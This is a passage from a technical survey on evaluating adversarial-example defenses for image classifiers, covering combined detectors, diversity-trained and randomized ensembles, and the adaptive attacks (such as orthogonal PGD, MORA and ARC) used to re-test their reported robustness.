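Even if the detectors were independent, an attacker who knows about them could look for an image that all three miss. The 10% miss rate describes images from an attack that ignores the detectors. If S_j is the set of perturbations that fool the classifier and get past detector j, the attacker needs only one point in S_1 ∩ S_2 ∩ S_3. With a combined miss rate of 0.1%, 1,000 independent random attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success, and gradients make the search far more efficient. Combining detectors can also increase the number of clean images rejected, since three detectors that each reject 5% could together reject up to 15%.

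### Three combinations from 2017

He, Wei and colleagues (2017) tested three combined defenses in *Adversarial Example Defenses*. Their attack has no fixed budget. It looks for the smallest change that works by minimizing

‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · J(F(x′), y),

where J is a penalty for failing to fool the classifier F, and c sets the balance between the two terms. Such an attack nearly always succeeds eventually, so the informative result is the average ℓ2 distortion it needs, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. They sampled 100 test images from each dataset and dropped those the classifier already got wrong.

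The first defense, feature squeezing, classifies three versions of each image: the original, one with fewer color levels, and one smoothed by a median filter. Its designers expected color reduction to erase small changes to many pixels, and smoothing to erase large changes to a few. The defense rejects an image if the class probabilities for any two versions differ by more than a threshold. The designers reported a detection accuracy of 99.74% against attacks that were not designed to evade it.

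Color reduction has no useful gradient, so He and colleagues followed the gradients of the other two versions from random starting points and kept only images that passed the complete defense. The attack succeeded on every image. On CIFAR-10, beating the whole defense took less distortion than beating color reduction alone, because the color-reduced image no longer has to be misclassified. The attacker only needs the model to misclassify the original version and give similar probabilities for the other versions. Suppose the model gives the wrong class 55% on the original version and 45% on the reduced one, with the right class getting the rest. The model still classifies the reduced version correctly, but the probabilities differ by a total of only 0.2, below the threshold of about 0.31.

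The second defense, specialists+1, uses 21 networks on MNIST. For each digit, one specialist covers the digits most often confused with it and another covers the rest. A generalist covers all ten. If the generalist and every specialist that covers a digit choose that digit, the system averages their outputs. Otherwise it averages all 21. It rejects images that it classifies with low confidence. The attack picks a wrong digit at random as its target and sums the losses of only the networks that can output that digit. He et al. kept only adversarial images that the ensemble misclassified more confidently than it classified the average clean image. The attack succeeded on at least 99% of images, with 6% more distortion than was needed to fool a single network at similar confidence.

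The June 2017 preprint of *Adversarial Example Defenses* had put that increase at 81%. It apparently compared a targeted attack on the ensemble with an easier, untargeted attack on a single network.

The third defense combines three unrelated detectors, which He and colleagues named after each detector's lead designer. Gong's is a network trained to tell clean images from adversarial ones. Metzen's is similar but takes the classifier's internal features as input. Feinman's checks whether the features in the last hidden layer resemble those of training images. The defense rejects an image if any detector flags it.

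He and colleagues attacked all three with a construction from Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*. Let D_j be the score of detector j, which is positive when it flags an image. The construction adds "adversarial" to the classifier's N classes as an extra class with the score

G_{N+1}(x) = (1 + max_j D_j(x)) · max_i F_i(x).

As long as the classifier's highest score is positive, the extra class wins exactly when at least one detector flags the image. An ordinary attack that aims for a wrong class other than the extra one therefore has to fool the classifier and all three detectors, and it succeeded every time.

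| Combined defense | Compared with | Distortion for the comparison | Distortion for the combination | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing, MNIST | Color reduction alone | 3.86 | 4.76 | +23% |
| Feature squeezing, CIFAR-10 | Color reduction alone | 0.945 | 0.601 | −36% |
| Specialists+1, MNIST | One ordinary network | 3.65 | 3.87 | +6% |
| Three detectors, CIFAR-10 | No detector | 0.11 | 0.18 | +60% |

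Carlini and Wagner had attacked the same detectors one at a time on CIFAR-10. Gong's raised the distortion needed for an attack by less than 5% and Metzen's by 34%. Feinman's didn't work, since it rated the adversarial image as more normal than the original 80% of the time. The combination's 60% increase may therefore be a modest gain over the best single detector, but the comparison is rough because the undefended networks in the two papers needed different amounts of distortion.

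The detectors' failures were far from independent. Of the images that He and colleagues optimized against Metzen's detector alone, 51% also fooled Gong's and 92% fooled Feinman's, so between 43% and 51% fooled all three.

He et al. described all these distortions as small. That is fair for CIFAR-10, where changing every pixel value by the usual 8/255 gives an ℓ2 distortion of 1.74, but more debatable for MNIST, where a distortion of 4.76 is equivalent to changing every pixel by 17% of the full range. Carlini and Wagner wrote that people can begin to notice changes at 3.81. Attacking an undefended MNIST network required a distortion of only 1.38, so feature squeezing did make the attacker's changes larger, mostly through color reduction.

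All these distortions are upper bounds, because a better attack might need less. In the preprint's appendix, a different attack on color reduction needed a distortion of 7.49, almost twice the 3.86 in the table.

### Building a joint objective

An attack on a combined defense should match the defense's decision rule. If any component can reject the image, the attacker has to fool them all, but if three components take a majority vote, fooling two is enough. An approximate match sometimes works well enough. EMPIR, for example, takes a majority vote among three networks with different numerical precision. Tramèr and colleagues instead attacked the average of the networks' probabilities, which reduced EMPIR's accuracy to 1.5% at a perturbation budget of 0.031.

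The simplest joint objective is the sum of the components' losses. If one loss is much larger than the others, the attacker can use a weighted sum, Σ_j w_j L_j, but the weights need tuning. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun et al., 2021) pointed out that the right weights at the start of an attack may be wrong by the end. A weighted sum can also waste the budget by pushing a detector's score far below its threshold while the classifier still gives the correct answer.

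Another option is to attack whichever component currently resists most. If L_j is low when component j is fooled, the objective is

min_δ max_j L_j(δ).

The max_j D_j in the three-detector attack does this for the detectors. But the hardest component can change from step to step, which makes the search unstable. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*, smoothed it by letting the weights adjust during the attack:

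min_δ max_w Σ_j w_j L_j(δ) − (γ/2) ‖w − 1/K‖².

K is the number of components, and the weights are non-negative and sum to one. A large γ keeps the weights nearly equal, while a γ close to zero puts all the weight on the component that is hardest to attack. The attack alternates between changing the image and shifting weight toward the components with the highest loss.

Wang and colleagues tried this on four MNIST networks with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2:

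| Weights | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B | Accuracy of C | Accuracy of D | Images that fooled all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1.05% | 0.07% | 41.10% | 35.03% | 48.17% |
| Adjusted during the attack | 2.47% | 0.37% | 7.39% | 5.81% | 90.16% |

With equal weights, the attack kept targeting A and B, which it already fooled nearly every time, and neglected C and D. The four networks also tended to fail on the same images. If their failures had been independent, the equal-weight attack would have fooled all four on only 38% of images.

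This approach suits defenses where the attacker must fool every component. Against a majority vote, it could waste effort on a hard-to-fool network whose vote the attacker doesn't need. If a component has no usable gradient, *Min-Max Optimization without Gradients* (2019) gives a gradient-free version of the attack.

### When the joint attack fails

A joint attack can fail because its goals conflict. Bryniarski and colleagues noted that the gradients for fooling a classifier and its detector often point in nearly opposite directions, so each step undoes the last. They first tried a selective attack, which works on the classifier until it is fooled and then on the detector, switching back whenever necessary. Their orthogonal attack also removes the part of each step that would affect the other goal. If g_f and g_d are the gradients of the classifier's and detector's losses, a step on the classifier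 follows

g_f − (g_f · g_d / ‖g_d‖²) g_d.

For example, let g_f = (1, 0) and g_d = (−0.8, 0.6). A step along g_f alone undoes progress on the detector at 80% of the fastest rate. The formula gives (0.36, 0.48), which is perpendicular to g_d. A small step in that direction leaves the detector's loss almost unchanged and improves the classifier's loss at 60% of the fastest rate. If the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, the formula gives zero, and no small step can help with one goal without hurting the other.

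Bryniarski and colleagues used the orthogonal and selective attacks on the Honeypot defense, which plants hidden patterns in a network during training so that attacks drift toward them and a detector can recognize the result. The defense's designers had reported that attacks succeeded 2% of the time. At the same perturbation budget of 0.01, with the detector set to reject 5% of clean images, the orthogonal attack succeeded 100% of the time and the selective attack 99.8%. When the detector rejected half of clean images, they succeeded 93% and 50.5% of the time, respectively. Bryniarski and colleagues also reduced the accuracy of three other detection defenses to 0%.

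One component with masked gradients can also spoil a joint attack. Its loss still counts toward the total, but its gradient is zero or unreliable, so the attack improves only on the other components. Carlini and Wagner had a related problem when attacking a detector that measures how much a network's predictions vary under dropout. They built the same kind of extra class, but the detector still caught 60% of the adversarial examples. The detector's score came from probabilities instead of raw scores, so it varied too widely in size for any single setting of c to work.

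The code that combines an ensemble's outputs can also mask gradients. Tramèr and colleagues re-tested an ensemble in which each network answers a yes-or-no question about the image, and the system picks the class whose expected answers match best. The code applied a sigmoid, a logarithm, a softmax and another logarithm, which made the gradients numerically unstable. They removed the unnecessary steps and used a loss on the raw scores, which reduced accuracy to below 20% at a perturbation budget of 0.031. Repeated attacks aimed at each wrong class reduced it to below 5%, compared with the 57% originally reported.

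An evaluator can look for several signs of such failures:

- The joint attack does worse than an attack on one component, as it did on Strauss and colleagues' ten averaged networks.
- One component's loss barely changes during the attack. The evaluator should attack that component alone, using BPDA if it has no useful derivative.
- Two losses take turns improving and getting worse. A strongly negative cosine between their gradients confirms the conflict.
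- The attack fails on some images even with an unlimited budget. The ensemble of yes-or-no networks kept nearly 40% accuracy in its original evaluation at a budget of 0.5, which is enough to turn every image a uniform gray.

Tramèr and colleagues saw the last of these signs in a defense for speech recognition, where the designers' own attack often failed even with unlimited distortion. The defense compares the transcript of part of a recording with the transcript of the whole. Tramèr and colleagues aimed both transcripts at the same fixed target phrase, instead of pushing the partial one toward the current full transcript, so that fooling the recognizer and passing the comparison no longer conflicted. Their attack always succeeded, with a median distortion of 46 on a scale of 65,536, compared with 41 for the undefended system.

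A weak joint attack can make combined defenses look much stronger than they are. *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) reports that less than 7% of attacked images fooled both its classifier and its detector. But the joint attack also did worse than an earlier attack on the undefended network, which the paper attributes to a weaker gradient signal, so the low success rate may be due more to a weak attack than to a strong defense.

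### Evidence that combining helps

Three failed combinations don't prove that every combination fails. He et al. concluded that combining weak defenses "does not automatically improve" robustness, and they left open the possibility that future work might find an effective combination.

Meng et al. (2020), in *Ensembles of Many Diverse Weak Defenses can be Strong*, replied that combining weak defenses can work if they are diverse enough. Their system, *ATHENA*, trains each network on images altered in a different way, then combines the outputs, for instance by majority vote. Nobody appears to have published an independent re-test. Other designers train the networks together to make different mistakes, which addresses the independence problem more directly.

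Layering defenses can also make an attack harder, especially for an attacker who doesn't know all of them. *Optimal Zero-Shot Detector for Multi-Armed Attacks* (2024) argues that an attacker needs access to every detector and must know which ones are currently in use, since the defender can always add another. This advantage depends on secrecy, so a white-box test won't show it.

A combination of defenses can clearly outperform each of its components and still be weak. *A Minimax Approach Against Multi-Armed Adversarial Attacks Detection* (2023) combined four detectors trained on attacks designed to evade them. The combination ranked an adversarial CIFAR-10 image as more suspicious than a clean one 54.6% of the time, compared with 26% to 36% for the individual detectors and 50% for random guessing. To catch 95% of the attacks, the combined detector would have to reject 73% of clean images.

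Some combinations include adversarial training, which has held up on its own, but the gains from adding other components have mostly disappeared under re-testing. Mixup inference blends the input with other images and averages the network's raw scores. Its designers reported about 57% accuracy under an adaptive attack, compared with 42.5% for the adversarially trained network alone. Tramèr and colleagues reduced the combination's accuracy to 43.9% and expected more steps or repeats to lower it further. They also re-tested a system with a separate adversarially trained detector for each class. With the system set to reject 5% of clean images, its accuracy fell from 55% to 37%, below that of ordinary adversarial training. Adding ME-Net made an adversarially trained network less robust.

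Adv-BNN's higher accuracy on clean images in Zimmermann's re-test comes closest to a lasting gain, but Adv-BNN was also less robust at the larger budget.

Later work trains the whole combination against joint attacks. *Generating Adversarial Examples with Task Oriented Multi-Objective Optimization* (2023) trains ensembles on images designed to fool every member at once, and reports better robustness under PGD than with ordinary adversarial training. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) trains a detector on adversarial examples aimed at the detector itself. Neither method appears to have been independently re-tested.

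## Testing ensembles trained to make different mistakes

Networks trained separately on the same data tend to fail on the same adversarial examples, so combining them adds little protection. Some designers therefore train the members of an ensemble together, with an objective that favors different weaknesses. An evaluator has to test such an ensemble both with attacks computed on other models and with attacks computed on the ensemble itself.

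### Why adversarial examples transfer

One explanation is that networks learn similar non-robust features, which are patterns in images that help to predict the label but that a tiny change can erase or reverse. *DVERGE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) drew on earlier evidence that this happens when networks are trained on the same data. A perturbation that changes these features for one network then changes them for the others.

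Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, use loss gradients to explain why one perturbation can fool several networks in an ensemble. If two networks' loss gradients point in similar directions, a perturbation that raises one loss probably raises the other. Each network is also vulnerable in many directions, so two networks are likely to share some of them.

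Designers hope that very different networks will rarely misclassify the same perturbed input. No member would then have to be robust on its own, and the ensemble could avoid the loss of clean accuracy that adversarial training usually causes.

### Four training objectives

ADP, short for adaptive diversity promoting, works on the probabilities that networks give to wrong classes. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, trained the members to spread those probabilities over different wrong classes. For a photo of a dog, one network might give 70% to dog and 10% each to car, frog and ship, while another gives 70% to dog and 10% each to plane, truck and cat. A perturbation that pushes the first network toward "frog" may then leave the second unmoved. Besides the usual loss, training maximizes

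α · H(F) + β · log det(MᵀM),

where H(F) is the entropy of the averaged prediction and each column of M holds one network's wrong-class probabilities, scaled to length 1. The determinant is 1 when the columns are perpendicular and 0 when any two coincide. Without the entropy term, the best solution gives the correct class 100%, which leaves nothing to diversify. ADP applies all this to clean images, so it doesn't directly control how predictions change when the pixels do.

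Kariyappa and Qureshi's method, GAL (gradient alignment loss), penalizes similar gradients directly. If g_a is the gradient of network a's loss with respect to the pixels, the penalty is

log Σ_{a<b} exp(cos(g_a, g_b)),

a smooth stand-in for the largest cosine between any two networks.

DVERGE separates the networks' non-robust features. Take two training images, a cat x and a truck x_s. For network j, DVERGE looks for an image z that stays close to the truck but produces the cat's internal features f_j(x):

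min_z ‖f_j(z) − f_j(x)‖² with ‖z − x_s‖∞ ≤ ε.

The result still looks like a truck, but network j tends to label it a cat. DVERGE then trains the other networks to label it a truck. Every network takes a turn as j. This resembles adversarial training, except that each network learns from examples aimed at the others. A network can therefore keep non-robust features, as long as the others use different ones.

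The fourth method comes from *TRS* (2021), short for "transferability reduced smooth". For each pair of networks F and G, it penalizes

λ_a · |cos(g_F, g_G)| + λ_b · max_{‖x̂ − x‖∞ ≤ δ} ( ‖g_F(x̂)‖ + ‖g_G(x̂)‖ ).

The first term makes the gradients perpendicular, whereas GAL's penalty is lowest when two networks have opposite gradients, which would make them contradict each other. The second term shrinks the gradients at the nearby point where they are largest. Shrinking a network's gradients can make it more robust even on its own.

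### TRS's bound on transfer

As with DRIFT's filters, perpendicular gradients alone can't stop a single perturbation from working against both networks. If θ is the angle between two networks' gradients, a perturbation aimed midway between them makes an angle of θ/2 with each. When θ is 90 degrees, this perturbation still raises each network's loss at 71% of the fastest possible rate.

The bound in *TRS* includes this effect. It covers an attack with an ℓ2 budget of ε that tries to make both networks output a chosen wrong label y_t. The probability that both classify the original image correctly, and both output y_t after the attack, is at most

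(ξ_F + ξ_G) / ( ℓ_min − εB · (1 + √((1 + S)/2)) − βε² ).

- ξ_F and ξ_G are the networks' average losses on clean data.
- ℓ_min is the smallest loss that either network has for the label y_t on any input.
- B is an upper limit on the length of either network's gradient.
- β measures smoothness: moving the image a distance d changes either gradient by at most βd.
- S is the largest cosine similarity between the two gradients, so the square root is cos(θ/2) for the most closely aligned pair.

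The theorem assumes that these limits hold for every input and label, and that ε is small enough to keep the denominator positive. It implies that few perturbations fool both networks if the networks are accurate, start far from predicting y_t, and have small, slowly changing gradients that point in different directions.

Suppose the two average losses are 0.1, ℓ_min is 4, εB is 1 and βε² is 0.5. The bound is then 13% for parallel gradients and 11% for perpendicular ones. Halving the length of the parallel gradients lowers it to 8%, so length matters more than direction in this example.

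The bound doesn't certify a trained ensemble, because the theorem needs limits that hold everywhere and training only shrinks and separates the gradients around the training images. Taken literally, ℓ_min also covers images that belong to class y_t. An accurate network's loss on those images is close to zero, which makes the denominator negative.

An experiment in the same paper gives better evidence that smoothness matters. A CIFAR-10 ensemble trained with only the cosine penalty had 0.0% accuracy under 50-step PGD at a budget of 0.01, compared with 50.5% for full TRS. Under a one-step attack at 0.02, the cosine-only ensemble did better, with 56.1% accuracy compared with 44.2% for TRS.

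### Transfer robustness and white-box robustness

Kariyappa and Qureshi claimed only that their ensemble resists perturbations computed on a different model, which is a much weaker property than resisting an attacker who has the whole ensemble. Their attacker trained a separate ensemble with the same architecture and data, then transferred the perturbations. On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 0.03, the most effective of five attacks reduced accuracy to 8.6% for an ensemble of five ordinary networks and to 50.0% for one of five GAL networks.

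Pang and colleagues claimed white-box robustness for ADP. They reported 48.4% accuracy under PGD for an ensemble of three ADP networks and 23.4% for an ensemble of three ordinary ones, at a perturbation budget of 0.01, about a third of the usual 8/255. They measured the transfer of adversarial examples only between members of the same ensemble.

Yang and colleagues ran both kinds of test on several methods, using ensembles of ResNet-20, a small image network. These are the results for eight networks on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.03:

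| Training | No attack | Transfer from ordinary ensembles | Transfer from ensembles trained the same way | White-box PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4% | 0% | not listed | 0% |
| ADP | 93.4% | 0% | 1.4% | 2.5% |
| GAL | 92.4% | 21.7% | 5.4% | 0.9% |
| DVERGE | 91.1% | 65.0% | 32.0% | 10.7% |
| Adversarial training | 79.4% | 74.9% | not listed | 48.9% |

In the transfer tests, an image counted as correct only if the ensemble classified all 30 perturbed versions of it correctly. DVERGE's accuracy of 65.0% on these tests still halved when the attacker trained DVERGE ensembles to compute the perturbations, and it fell to 10.7% when the attacker had white-box access. ADP was more accurate against white-box attacks than against transfer attacks, which Yang and colleagues recognized as a possible sign of gradient masking.

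Low transfer between members doesn't make an ensemble robust. In an ensemble of three DVERGE networks, only 3% to 6% of the perturbations that fooled one member also fooled another, compared with 60% to 70% for ADP. White-box PGD still reduced the DVERGE ensemble's accuracy to 2.2%. An attack on the whole ensemble searches for a perturbation that changes the combined prediction, so it doesn't rely on a perturbation computed on one member happening to fool the others.

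Robustness to transfer attacks can improve while white-box robustness gets worse. Yang and colleagues raised the distance that DVERGE allows between z and x_s from 0.05 to 0.07 in an ensemble of five networks. Accuracy under transfer attacks with a budget of 0.03 rose from 57.2% to 66.5%, but accuracy under white-box attacks with a budget of 0.01 fell from 48.9% to 42.3%.

*TRS* reports the best results of the four methods under iterative attacks. At a transfer budget of 0.06 on CIFAR-10, its ensemble kept over 25% accuracy and every other ensemble fell below 6%. Under white-box PGD with 50 steps, the results were:

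| Training | Budget 0.01 | Budget 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| ADP | 9.0% | 0.1% |
| GAL | 8.3% | 0.6% |
| DVERGE | 37.1% | 10.5% |
| TRS | 50.5% | 15.1% |

### How ADP and EMPIR failed

Tramèr and colleagues had already reduced ADP's 48.4% accuracy to zero in their re-evaluation. They were suspicious because, at a budget of 0.02, ADP's reported accuracy (30.4%) was higher than that of a strong adversarially trained model (27.8%). The original attacks had also taken only ten steps, each a tenth of the budget ε. These attacks could move a pixel by at most ε in total, but from a random starting point the far edge of the allowed range can be almost 2ε away.

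Using the designers' code and trained networks, they strengthened the attack one change at a time:

| Attack on ADP at a budget of 0.01 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original PGD, 10 steps | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| 250 steps, three runs per image | 7% |
| Brendel and Bethge's attack added | 5% |
| That attack repeated on the remaining images | 0% |

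Brendel and Bethge's attack starts from a heavily perturbed image that the ensemble already misclassifies, then follows the decision boundary back toward the original image, whereas PGD starts at or near the original. ADP's first evaluation used several attacks, but three were closely related to PGD and could fail for the same reason.

EMPIR, the majority vote among networks of different numerical precision, was easier to break. On CIFAR-10, one of its three networks has full precision, another uses 4 bits for weights and 2 for the values passed between layers, and the third uses 2 bits for both. Such coarse rounding has no useful derivative, but the designers' code already contained a BPDA-style replacement for it.

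Tramèr and colleagues attacked the averaged probabilities with only 100 steps of PGD and reduced accuracy to 1.5% at a budget of 0.031. The original evaluation used 40 steps and reported 13.5% accuracy at a budget of 0.1, about three times as large.

### Attacking the members separately

More attack steps were enough to expose most of ADP's weakness, but attacking GAL and DVERGE also requires a different loss. Yu, Gao and Xu (2022) found in *MORA* that PGD stalls on these ensembles for two reasons. Diversity training pushes the members' gradients apart, so they partly cancel when averaged. Softmax also makes the gradient of a very confident member nearly vanish.

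The attacker also doesn't have to fool every member. Suppose two of three networks give the correct class a probability of 60% and the third gives it 5%, with the rest going to one wrong class. Two networks are right, but the average probability of the wrong class is 58%. Yu and colleagues tested ensembles of eight and found that fooling three members was often enough when the ensemble averaged probabilities, and fooling two was often enough when it averaged raw scores.

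Their attack, MORA, gives each member a weight that changes at every step. Let k_m be the lead of the correct class over the best wrong class in member m's raw scores, and k_E the same lead in the ensemble's output. The weight is

w_m = ∂k_E / ∂k_m,

which measures how much the ensemble's lead shrinks when that member's lead does. Once a member is fooled, its weight drops to zero. For an ensemble that averages probabilities, the weight of a member not yet fooled is proportional to

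q_m · (1 + p_m − q_m),

where p_m and q_m are the member's probabilities for the correct class and the best wrong one, calculated after dividing the raw scores by a constant τ.

This gives more weight to members that are close to changing their answer. With two classes and τ = 1, a member with a lead of 1 gets about 4,300 times the weight of a member with a lead of 10. Yu and colleagues used τ = 5, which cuts the ratio to about 2.4, so confident members still influence the attack.

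MORA adds up the members' raw scores using these weights and divides the total by the correct class's lead, so that the lead becomes 1 and the gradient doesn't vanish. It does the same to the ensemble's own output, mixes the two, and computes cross-entropy on the result. The strongest version also tries each wrong class as a target. At a budget of 0.01 on CIFAR-10, ensembles that average probabilities scored as follows:

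| Ensemble | PGD, 500 steps | AutoAttack | MORA, strongest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADP, 3 networks | 6.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| ADP, 8 networks | 9.2% | 3.9% | 1.3% |
| GAL, 3 networks | 8.1% | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| GAL, 8 networks | 53.4% | 37.5% | 27.4% |
| DVERGE, 3 networks | 44.5% | 30.6% | 25.3% |
| DVERGE, 8 networks | 59.1% | 56.7% | 55.6% |
| TRS, 3 networks | 14.0% | 8.5% | 7.6% |
| TRS, 8 networks | 18.0% | 16.5% | 15.6% |

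The eight-network DVERGE ensemble was the most robust, and its 55.6% accuracy is close to the 56.5% its designers measured at this budget. But none of these ensembles kept more than 2.4% accuracy at a budget of 0.03.

The TRS rows provide little evidence about the original TRS ensemble because Yu and colleagues couldn't get the trained networks and trained their own with the published code. Their versions had only 69% to 73% accuracy on clean images, and ordinary PGD reduced this to between 14% and 18%, far below the 50.5% in the TRS paper. MORA lowered accuracy by only another two to six points. These results neither confirm nor refute the original 50.5%, which remains an upper bound on that ensemble's robust accuracy.

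The adaptive weights in MORA (model-reweighing attack) account for only part of its success. When Yu and colleagues added the attack's components one by one, the accuracy of an ensemble of five GAL networks that averages their probabilities fell from 43.2% under plain PGD to 16.1%. Using the members' raw scores contributed 7.9 points to the drop, a better step-size schedule 6.7, momentum 5.6 and the adaptive weights 2.1. The weights mattered more when the ensemble took a majority vote, where they lowered accuracy from 21.1% to 12.9%.

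An evaluator can get some of this benefit without MORA by changing how the ensemble combines its outputs. When Yu and colleagues averaged the DVERGE networks' raw scores instead of their probabilities, ordinary PGD came within 1.2 points of MORA. Perturbations computed on the raw-score version are worth transferring to the original ensemble. Averaging raw scores doesn't always work, since PGD still overestimated the robustness of the eight GAL networks by 23 points.

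Averaging raw scores instead of probabilities also made the DVERGE ensembles more robust. With three networks, it raised accuracy under MORA from 25.3% to 36.8%.

### Comparison with adversarial training

An ensemble of eight networks takes about eight times as much computation to run as one of its members, so a fair baseline would be a single adversarially trained network of the same total size. The main experiments on these four methods don't include one. The closest substitute is Yang and colleagues' ensemble of eight ResNet-20s, adversarially trained as a single model.

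The adversarially trained ensemble was far more robust to white-box attacks than DVERGE, by 48.9% to 10.7% at a budget of 0.03 and by 70.9% to 56.5% at 0.01. It took only slightly longer to train, at 11.5 hours compared with 10.5 for three DVERGE networks. DVERGE's advantages were accuracy on clean images, 91.1% compared with 79.4%, and resistance to weak transfer attacks. Against perturbations from ordinary ensembles, DVERGE led by 85.2% to 78.2% at a budget of 0.01 but no longer led at 0.02.

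A single large network might do better than eight small ones. Enlarging an ensemble from three adversarially trained ResNet-20s to eight raised white-box accuracy only from 48.2% to 48.9%, and Yang and colleagues noted that adversarial training needs much larger networks than ordinary training.

They also combined DVERGE with adversarial training. Eight networks trained this way were 5.6 points more accurate on clean images than with adversarial training alone and 1.4 points more accurate under white-box attack at a budget of 0.01, but 8.1 points less accurate at 0.03. This may be a reasonable trade if the attacker can make only very small changes. Pang and colleagues reported that adding ADP to adversarial training raised accuracy from 32.8% to 36.2% at a budget of 0.02, but they used the same ten-step PGD attack that had overestimated ADP's robustness.

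When Yu and colleagues attacked the combination of DVERGE and adversarial training at a perturbation size of 0.03, accuracy was 42.7% with three networks, 40.8% with five and 39.4% with eight. They concluded that larger ensembles can harm robustness. Yang and colleagues had already offered a narrower explanation, that DVERGE's part of the training loss grows with the number of networks and eventually outweighs the adversarial part. Ensembles trained only adversarially didn't become less robust as they grew, which supports this explanation.

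Newer methods often build on adversarial training or on the same four objectives. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes variants of adversarial training that use adversarial examples from many public models, and others that save time by using faster but weaker attacks. The re-evaluation of ME-Net suggested that training with weak attacks is risky. *Two is Better than One* (2025) builds compact ensembles with ADP, GAL, DVERGE or a fourth objective. With ResNet-18, the four versions scored within two points of one another on every measure, so the choice of objective seems to have made little difference there.

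## Testing ensembles that pick a model at random

Ensembles trained for diversity usually run every member on every image. A randomized ensemble instead draws one member for each query and returns only that member's answer. If it draws member i with probability α_i, its expected accuracy on an attacked image is

Σ_i α_i · 1{f_i(x + δ) = y},

where 1{·} is 1 if the member answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't. Each query takes only as much computation as a single network. The attacker knows the members and their probabilities, but not which one will answer.

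### A game with two classifiers

Suppose an image is a single number x, initially 0, and its correct class is "plus". One classifier answers "plus" when 1 + x is positive, and the other when 1 − x is positive, so both are right at 0. An attacker with a budget of 2 can fool the first by changing x to −2 and the second by changing x to 2, so either classifier alone has 0% robust accuracy on this image. No value of x fools both, so a defender who picks one by a fair coin toss has 50% robust accuracy.

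An attack that averages gradients (EOT) can miss an adversarial example that exists. At x = 0, the two models' gradients are equal and opposite, so their average is zero, PGD never moves, and the evaluator reports 100% robust accuracy. More samples wouldn't help, because the average is already exact. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) used this construction in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* to prove that PGD on the averaged loss can fail in this way.

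A random start would avoid this problem, since the average loss rises on both sides of 0. But random starts also fail in a slightly different example. Let the image have two pixels, and let the attacker move it by an ℓ2 distance of at most 1. The first classifier errs once the first pixel rises by more than 0.8, and the second errs once the second pixel does. Fooling both would take a distance of 1.13, so the attacker can fool only one, and the true accuracy of the coin toss is again 50%. If each classifier's score is its remaining distance to the boundary, the average cross-entropy is 0.58 when the attacker uses the full distance on one pixel. It is 0.65 when the attacker moves diagonally, which raises each pixel by 0.71 and fools neither classifier. Even an attack that always found the highest average loss would therefore give a measured accuracy of 100%.

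Perdomo and Singer (2019) warned in *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* that an attack on the average of several classifiers can be arbitrarily ineffective.

### The game-theoretic case for randomizing

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues made the best-known argument for random choice in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*. In their game, the defender picks a classifier and the attacker decides how to move each image within the budget. The attacker also incurs a penalty, weighted by a number λ between 0 and 1, either for each image it changes or for the distance it moves them. Without the penalty, the attacker loses nothing by moving images pointlessly, and the game can have a trivial equilibrium. With it, no pair of fixed strategies is stable, because each side can always improve its reply to the other.

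Their main theorem starts with any classifier h₁ and the best attack on it. Let h₂ be the classifier that does best against that attack. The defender uses h₁ with probability α and h₂ otherwise. When the penalty is for each changed image, and

max(λ, 1 − λ) < α < 1,

the mixture has a strictly lower penalized risk against its own best attack than h₁ has against its best attack.

The theorem covers two classes and a data distribution that spreads over the whole input space. It also assumes an attacker who doesn't randomize, but this doesn't weaken the attacker here, since a random mix of perturbations can't beat the best single one when the defender's probabilities are known. The penalty matters more because it limits the guaranteed improvement. In the proof, the improvement is at most 1 − α, and α must exceed 1 − λ, so the guaranteed improvement is smaller than λ and disappears as λ goes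 to zero. Ordinary robust accuracy has no penalty, so the theorem doesn't guarantee any improvement in it.

Pinot and colleagues used this idea in a defense called boosted adversarial training (BAT). It trains one network adversarially, generates adversarial examples against it, and trains a second network in the ordinary way on those examples. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, choosing the first network with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.2, they reported 55% accuracy under PGD, compared with 42% for adversarial training alone. Part of that lead came from the choice of baseline, because the mixture's first network already had 46% accuracy by itself.

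The evaluation looked careful. It computed the expectation over the two networks exactly, tried averaging the losses and averaging the raw scores, and used three random starts. Increasing the attack steps from 100 to 200 made no difference, and accuracy fell to zero as the perturbation budget grew.

### A check that needs no new attack

Dbouk and Shanbhag rebuilt BAT with several network designs. In their CIFAR-10 version with ResNet-20 networks, the first member had 45.7% accuracy under ordinary PGD and the second had 0%. The ensemble used the first member about 90% of the time and had 61.1% accuracy under PGD on the averaged loss.

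The members' own scores rule that figure out. An attacker can run PGD on each member separately and keep whichever perturbation does more damage to the ensemble. On the 54.3% of images where the first member fails, at most 10% accuracy remains. On the other 45.7%, fooling the second member leaves at most 90%. The ensemble's robust accuracy is therefore at most

0.543 × 10% + 0.457 × 90% = 46.5%.

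The same sum for the original defense gives 47.6%, below the reported 55%, if its second network also had no robustness of its own.

### How ARC attacks the members in turn

For linear classifiers with two classes, Dbouk and Shanbhag showed that each step of PGD on the averaged loss is equivalent to a step against a single classifier whose weights are a blend of the members' weights. That blended classifier may not be in the ensemble at all. Their own attack, ARC (short for "attacking randomized ensembles of classifiers"), aims at real members:

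1. Start with the member that the defense uses most often.
2. Approximate that member by a linear function near the current image, and find its closest decision boundary.
3. Add a push toward that boundary to the current perturbation. If the boundary is within reach, make the push long enough to cross it even after rescaling the total to the permitted size.
4. Keep the new perturbation only if the ensemble's expected accuracy does not go up.
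5. Move to the next member, and after the last one, start another round from the new image.

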